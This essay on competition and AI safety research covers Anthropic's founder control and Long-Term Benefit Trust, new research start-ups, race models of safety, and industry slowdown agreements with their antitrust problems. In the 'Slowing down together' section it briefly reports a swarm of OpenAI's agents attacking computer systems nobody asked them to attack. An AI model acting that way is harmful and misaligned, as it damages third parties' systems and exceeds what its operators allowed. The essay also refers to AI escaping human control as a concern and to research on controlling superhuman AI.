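According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of those votes, however many Anthropic sells. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the founders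 would keep control after doing so.

Founders who control the votes can ignore an investor's vote more easily than a fall in the share price. Suppose a large investor wants Anthropic to close a research group that costs $1 billion a year and has produced nothing useful. The investor cannot outvote the founders but can sell its shares. If enough other investors also sell and the price falls from $83 to $50, Anthropic would have to issue a billion new shares to raise $50 billion, instead of about 600 million. Employees paid partly in shares would also lose money, and some might leave for a rival.

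Their control could also lapse. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public's votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their jointly owned company for 90 days.

Shareholders don't vote on research budgets. Founders with voting control can stop outsiders from replacing directors who support a long-horizon project, but they can also close the project themselves. They might do this to use its chips in the race to build AI that develops its own successor.

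### The Trust and the law

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over the founders than the shareholders do. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of the seven directors, and the founders elect the other three. In October 2026 one of the five trustee seats was empty, and the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

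The Trust could replace directors who let managers close every project without a planned product. But it cannot assign chips to a researcher, and it may never hear of a project that ends because managers quietly refuse to give it compute. The Trust is meant to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with a public purpose, and a board could do that while funding very little exploratory research. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good body for governance but without special expertise in AI safety.

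Employees can check the Trust's power. One of the trustees' four directors is a designated director. If the trustees nominate this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, 凤凰网 reported, citing TechCrunch. A designated director with the employees' support could join the founders' three directors to form a majority, which may be why Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The voters in such a dispute would include both researchers who wanted more time and colleagues who wanted those researchers' chips for the next model.

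Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status helps to protect directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. It might also protect them if they fund a five-year research project, but they have no duty to fund one. They could equally argue that humanity will benefit most if Anthropic releases its next model before a less careful rival does. OpenAI's business has the same legal form, but its leaders refused Jerry Tworek's requests for more compute.

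*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. Whether it protects research therefore depends on what that group wants.

### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

Companies often sell shares with unequal voting rights. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves a company, because investors may accept weaker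 voting rights in the companies they most want to own.

Alphabet and Meta have long given their founders shares with extra votes, and both reorganised their research anyway. Mark Zuckerberg kept FAIR going through years when an impatient shareholder might have closed it, but he put it under Alexandr Wang after Llama 4 disappointed. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told DeepMind's staff to move faster. Both founders passed the pressure from rivals' models on to their researchers.

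Founder control gave these companies freedom from shareholders, but they used much of it to buy chips. Their managers could raise capital spending as much as they did without first persuading a majority of outside investors. Bernstein's explanation fits managers who worry about being dismissed, but Zuckerberg and Brin worried more about losing to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four new companies

Researchers who cannot persuade the founders of a large company can look for their own investors. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to develop safe AI more capable than people, without the distraction of revenue targets or products. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in the company. By July 2026 it had raised over $7 billion at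 a valuation of $32 billion but had released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

Nvidia invested again that month and agreed to give Safe Superintelligence about ten times as much compute. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia had seen this secret research first and said it included significant milestones. Showing an idea to a buyer can give it away, as Arrow pointed out, but Safe Superintelligence risked less by showing its research to Nvidia than it would have by showing it to OpenAI, because Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips. Nvidia's interest in selling chips also makes its praise weak evidence that the research will succeed.

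Yann LeCun, who left Meta because he thought language models were a dead end, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI is building world models for industry, robotics and health care, according to *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (Patience, 2026). The models use a design of LeCun's that predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every visible detail. An article on the Singapore Economic Development Board's website quotes LeCun as saying that AMI already had prototypes with "some level of common sense". The company was about three months old at the time, and he gave no test score.

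Tworek's company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for networks that scale better than the Transformer. It plans to automate its own research first, so that a small team with AI agents can do what used to take a whole organisation, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports a first round of $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. By May 2026 the company, which had no product for sale yet, was in early talks to raise another $300–500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion.

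Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals when he left Google during its August 2026 overhaul. Dean announced that it would automate machine learning, science and engineering. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led its first funding round, and Alphabet took part, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop. 赵 reported that Google also agreed to supply the company with cloud computing. In December the company was four months old, too young to judge by its results.

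AMI and Core Automation are better evidence than Discovery Loop that investors will fund neglected research, because they are pursuing methods that a frontier developer has turned down. Discovery Loop is working on automating AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already spending heavily on.

### How much research the money can buy

The table shows how many chips three of the companies could rent for three years, at $2 per chip-hour, if each spent half the money it had raised. It excludes the chips in Safe Superintelligence's new agreement with Nvidia.

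| Company | Money raised | Chips it could rent for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion | 67,000 |
| AMI | $1.03 billion | 9,800 |
| Core Automation | $100 million | 950 |

Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The three companies had raised about $8.1 billion in total, less than Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

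This is still enough for serious research. Microsoft trained its base model in about three weeks on 8,000 chips, so AMI could attempt a run of similar size if its chips were as fast. Core Automation would need about half a year for the same run and could do no other experiments during that time. Tests on small models would need less computing power, but they might not reveal an advantage that, like the Transformer's, grows with scale.

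Tworek may have fewer chips than OpenAI could easily have spared. His 950 would be about 0.05% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But he decides how to use them, and no one ranks his project against ChatGPT every month or two.

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from mid-2025, was more hopeful about small laboratories. It argued that compute was becoming more abundant and talent was now the bottleneck, so new companies could compete by hiring the best researchers. Sequoia invests in Safe Superintelligence, and the chip shortage in 2026 counts against its argument. Sequoia also pointed out that AI researchers have short contracts, so a rival can hire them at any time, as Meta did in 2025 when it recruited Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

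New companies have to satisfy investors too. Core Automation was discussing its second funding round within five months of Tworek's departure from OpenAI. Suppose a five-year project needs three rounds, and the company has an 80% chance of raising each. Its chance of raising all three is 51%, within the range in the earlier example for a project surviving five years of reviews at OpenAI. But failing to raise money may end all of a start-up's projects, whereas a bad review at OpenAI ends one project and its researchers join another.

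Famous founders can make investors more patient. The Decoder observed that neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had clearly justified its valuation, and that both seemed to rely on their founders' reputations. Sutskever has since kept raising money without publishing a result, which suggests that his investors will wait. Core Automation may have less time. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* warns that the company must prove its method before larger laboratories build similar ideas into their existing products.

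### Whether research shrinks or moves

Suppose a frontier developer closes ten exploratory groups, each testing one idea with 1,000 chips. Two of the groups have famous leaders, who start companies and each raise enough money for 10,000 chips. The other eight groups disband. Exploration now uses 20,000 chips, twice as many as before, but only two of the ten ideas are still being tested. Observers could disagree about whether long-horizon research has moved and grown or mostly stopped.

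Something like this probably happened in 2025 and 2026. LeCun and Tworek kept working on their own ideas, with more freedom than before. But investors can recognise a Turing Award winner more easily than a promising idea from an unknown researcher, and the hundreds of people who lost their jobs at Meta in October 2025 could not each raise a billion dollars. Many of those who found new jobs will have had to work on whatever their new employer wanted.

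The companies in Bernstein's study lost inventors and then bought technology from outside, and Alphabet may be doing something similar. It owns stakes in Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, so even though DeepMind is concentrating on Gemini, Alphabet would keep part of the value of research it might otherwise have lost entirely. But it cannot direct that research, and DeepMind's researchers will learn less from people who have left than they did when they worked together.

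Competition has also made some people rich enough to fund research without expecting a return. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The company has also put 5% of its equity, worth about $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. This money could pay for a great deal of the basic research that Arrow expected nonprofit bodies to fund, though the donors may prefer other causes, such as global health.

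Both the new companies and these gifts depend on high valuations for AI companies. If those valuations fell sharply, the gifts would shrink, and Alphabet and Nvidia would have less reason to invest in a laboratory with no product. The frontier developers would also be looking for savings, so long-horizon research could lose funding both at those developers and at the organizations it had moved to.

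## Safety research under competition

Donations may matter more for AI safety than for other long-horizon research, because companies find it especially hard to earn a return on safety. Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems that people misuse or that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Competition encourages some safety research. A bank will not buy an AI agent that leaks customer records or pretends to have finished a task, so a developer that fixes those faults can win the contract. Like work on chatbot features, this research brings in revenue within months and makes a difference customers can see.

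Research on controlling systems more capable than any that exist is much more vulnerable to competitive pressure. It yields benefits only once someone builds such a system, and customers cannot test the results before then. Even if the research works, its main benefit is preventing a disaster, which also helps rivals that did not fund it.

Suppose three companies would each lose $500 billion in a disaster, and a $1 billion research programme would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme is worth $500 million to each company and $1.5 billion to all three. No company would pay for it alone, although together they would gain. (The figures are invented, and the rest of society would have far more to lose.)

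Companies want to keep better training methods from rivals, but a company that discovers how to prevent a disaster wants its rivals to use the method, because a disaster at a rival would hurt it too. The prospect of imitation therefore deters safety research less than its cost does.

Safety research at risk of being cut can also prove useful sooner than expected. Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers worried about future systems developed some of the most effective ways of controlling current language models. A company that cuts such research may lose unplanned improvements to its products.

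### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the best-known model of how rivalry affects safety. The journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

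score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, know each other's capabilities, and have an enmity of 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1. The weaker team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to losing. To prevent this, the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.3. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and winning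 worthless. The stronger team therefore wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

In general, when capabilities are public:

winner's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The closest races are the most dangerous because two equally capable teams give up all their precautions. A team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win.

The table gives the average probability of disaster across all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* set to 2 and enmity set to 1.

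| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Danger usually increases with the number of competing teams. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, a team that gives up a little safety gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the lower safety matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely against four rivals than against one.

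As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Knowing about rivals' progress also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees that a rival is close knows it has to cut corners. Frontier developers know a good deal about each other from public tests, and OpenAI even published its record of pretraining loss, so their situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

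Lower enmity reduces the risk. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the 42% risk in the table falls to 23%. Google's shares in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI should lower enmity somewhat, since each investor gains when its rival succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to another way of sharing the prize, a promise by companies to give away part of any extreme profits.

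### How well the model fits AI companies

The model has one race with one winner, whereas the leading AI companies have so far survived losing the lead. A company that expects to survive has less reason to take risks than a team in the model. The model fits better if the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, as some developers expect.

The model treats precautions only as something that slows a team down, so it leaves out the safety work that customers pay for. It also assumes that a disaster destroys everything for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models an AI race in which a team that ignores safety may lose only its own winnings. That is closer to a chatbot scandal, which mainly harms the company responsible. A company has a selfish reason to prevent scandals, but when it weighs the risk of a shared disaster, it counts only its own part of the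 loss.

People seem to react to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were individuals playing a simplified game, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly a company with lawyers, regulators and a safety team would react.

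The model's largest omission for long-horizon research is the time it takes to learn how to make AI safe. A team in the model chooses its safety level directly, whereas a real company has to discover how to make its systems safe, which may take years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this process with three companies that divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger of every later AI model.

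Gan's analysis covers the companies' progress from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common limit on capabilities research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4%.

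A five-year safety project that began at the start of this period would finish three and a half years too late if the companies raced. Under the common limit, it would finish nine months before the period ended.

Extra compute helps less than extra time. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, but could otherwise race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. This result follows partly from Gan's assumptions that half of the safety learning at the starting rate needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. A field held back mainly by a shortage of chips would gain more from extra compute.

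Gan's model and the older one by Armstrong and colleagues seem to disagree about openness because they consider different kinds. In Gan's model, companies slow to the common pace if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, because none can then get ahead. In the older model, openness is dangerous because teams learn how strong their rivals are without becoming stronger themselves. A developer that publishes its test scores but not its methods creates this second kind of openness.

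### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how to control superhuman AI. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The team's work was long-horizon research, with a four-year goal, no certainty of success and no planned product.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that some of those who remained moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

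OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it would have taken up a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If OpenAI's compute had quadrupled each year after the announcement, roughly the rate that Epoch AI estimates, the same number of chips would have been 5% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after two. The pledge was most burdensome in its first year, when the team promised the compute was struggling to get chips, and OpenAI dissolved the team before the burden had shrunk much.

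People also left for reasons other than compute. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns predated November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Three directors focused on safety lost their seats, which he thought made the company's direction irreversible. He described the later departures as people "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems.

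Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of future AI systems and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He had quit that April, so he must have learned of the later departures from others. His estimate also depends on whom he included, since OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models. The estimate is useful as history, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's safety staffing in 2026.

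Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026 is more useful because the company explained what it counted. If half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter went to R&D, 6% of that half would be about $300 million. The 6% includes both work on the next release and work that may take years.

### Anthropic's commitments to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that critics raised this decision again when the company was about to sell shares.

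On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

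The signatories included Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Both could think Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved and still disagree about what the company should do instead. The signatures are therefore better evidence of broad distrust of Anthropic than of support for a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that halting AI development is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

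Amodei also thinks a successful company can improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition can therefore reward safety work that no customer pays for, because developers compete for researchers as well as customers.

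Mowshowitz doubts that the bargain is good. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its own standards are far too low. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

Rivals quickly copied one of Anthropic's practices. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, with offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But evaluators are visible and cost little compared with a training run. A company's decision to give a tenth of its chips to a five-year safety project would be harder for a rival to see and much more expensive to match.

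Amodei said in November that Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, its capabilities researchers would spend eight weeks of that year without its newest model.

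A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a race this close. But part of the delay protects Anthropic's own business, since a rival that stole the parameters could copy the model without paying to train it. Six weeks is also too short to help a safety project that needs years.

Gan's model supports Anthropic's claim that one company can achieve little alone. When one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. The critics' complaint is still fair. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do matters most when rivals are close, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it would have required a large sacrifice.

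### Slowing down together

If restraint by one company achieves little, the companies could slow down together, as Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His first step was outside evaluators, and his second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. The third was to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

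Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He considered this urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

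A common limit could make other long projects more attractive too. In the earlier example, a company facing a 30% yearly risk of being overtaken valued a chatbot improvement at 67 and a new learning method at 41. If a limit halved that risk without slowing the work, the chatbot improvement would be worth 78 and the learning method 86. But a new learning method would make models more capable, so the limit would probably slow its development. If the method took ten years instead of five, it would be worth only 25. Long-horizon safety research would gain the extra time without being slowed.

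On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

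The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including many agreements between competitors to limit output. According to Lawfare, a joint pause could look like one of these, because direct competitors would be agreeing on when to keep products off the market.

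Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days after his essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. They do not claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake.

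The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They cited no leaked emails or secret meetings. But executives can each support a slower pace without agreeing to one, and rivals can work together on safety without limiting what they sell. The evidence of a slowdown is also weak. Google released two frontier models within six weeks of the lawsuit, and the delay Amodei announced in November was Anthropic's own.

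Altman's view that safety work need not wait is right for much of that work. OpenAI can hire safety researchers, give them chips and publish their findings without a waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement on the speed of AI development, which no company can carry out alone.

Some critics distrust the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can gain from an agreement that preserves its position, even if its concern about safety is sincere. An agreement could also restrict price cuts or new products that pose no danger, which would hurt customers.

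Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without creating an exemption. Under a proposal published by Lawfare, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would state that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could help companies share the cost of safety research, including the $1 billion programme that none of the three companies in the example would fund alone. It would give less protection to an agreement on speed, which reduces risk the most in Gan's model.
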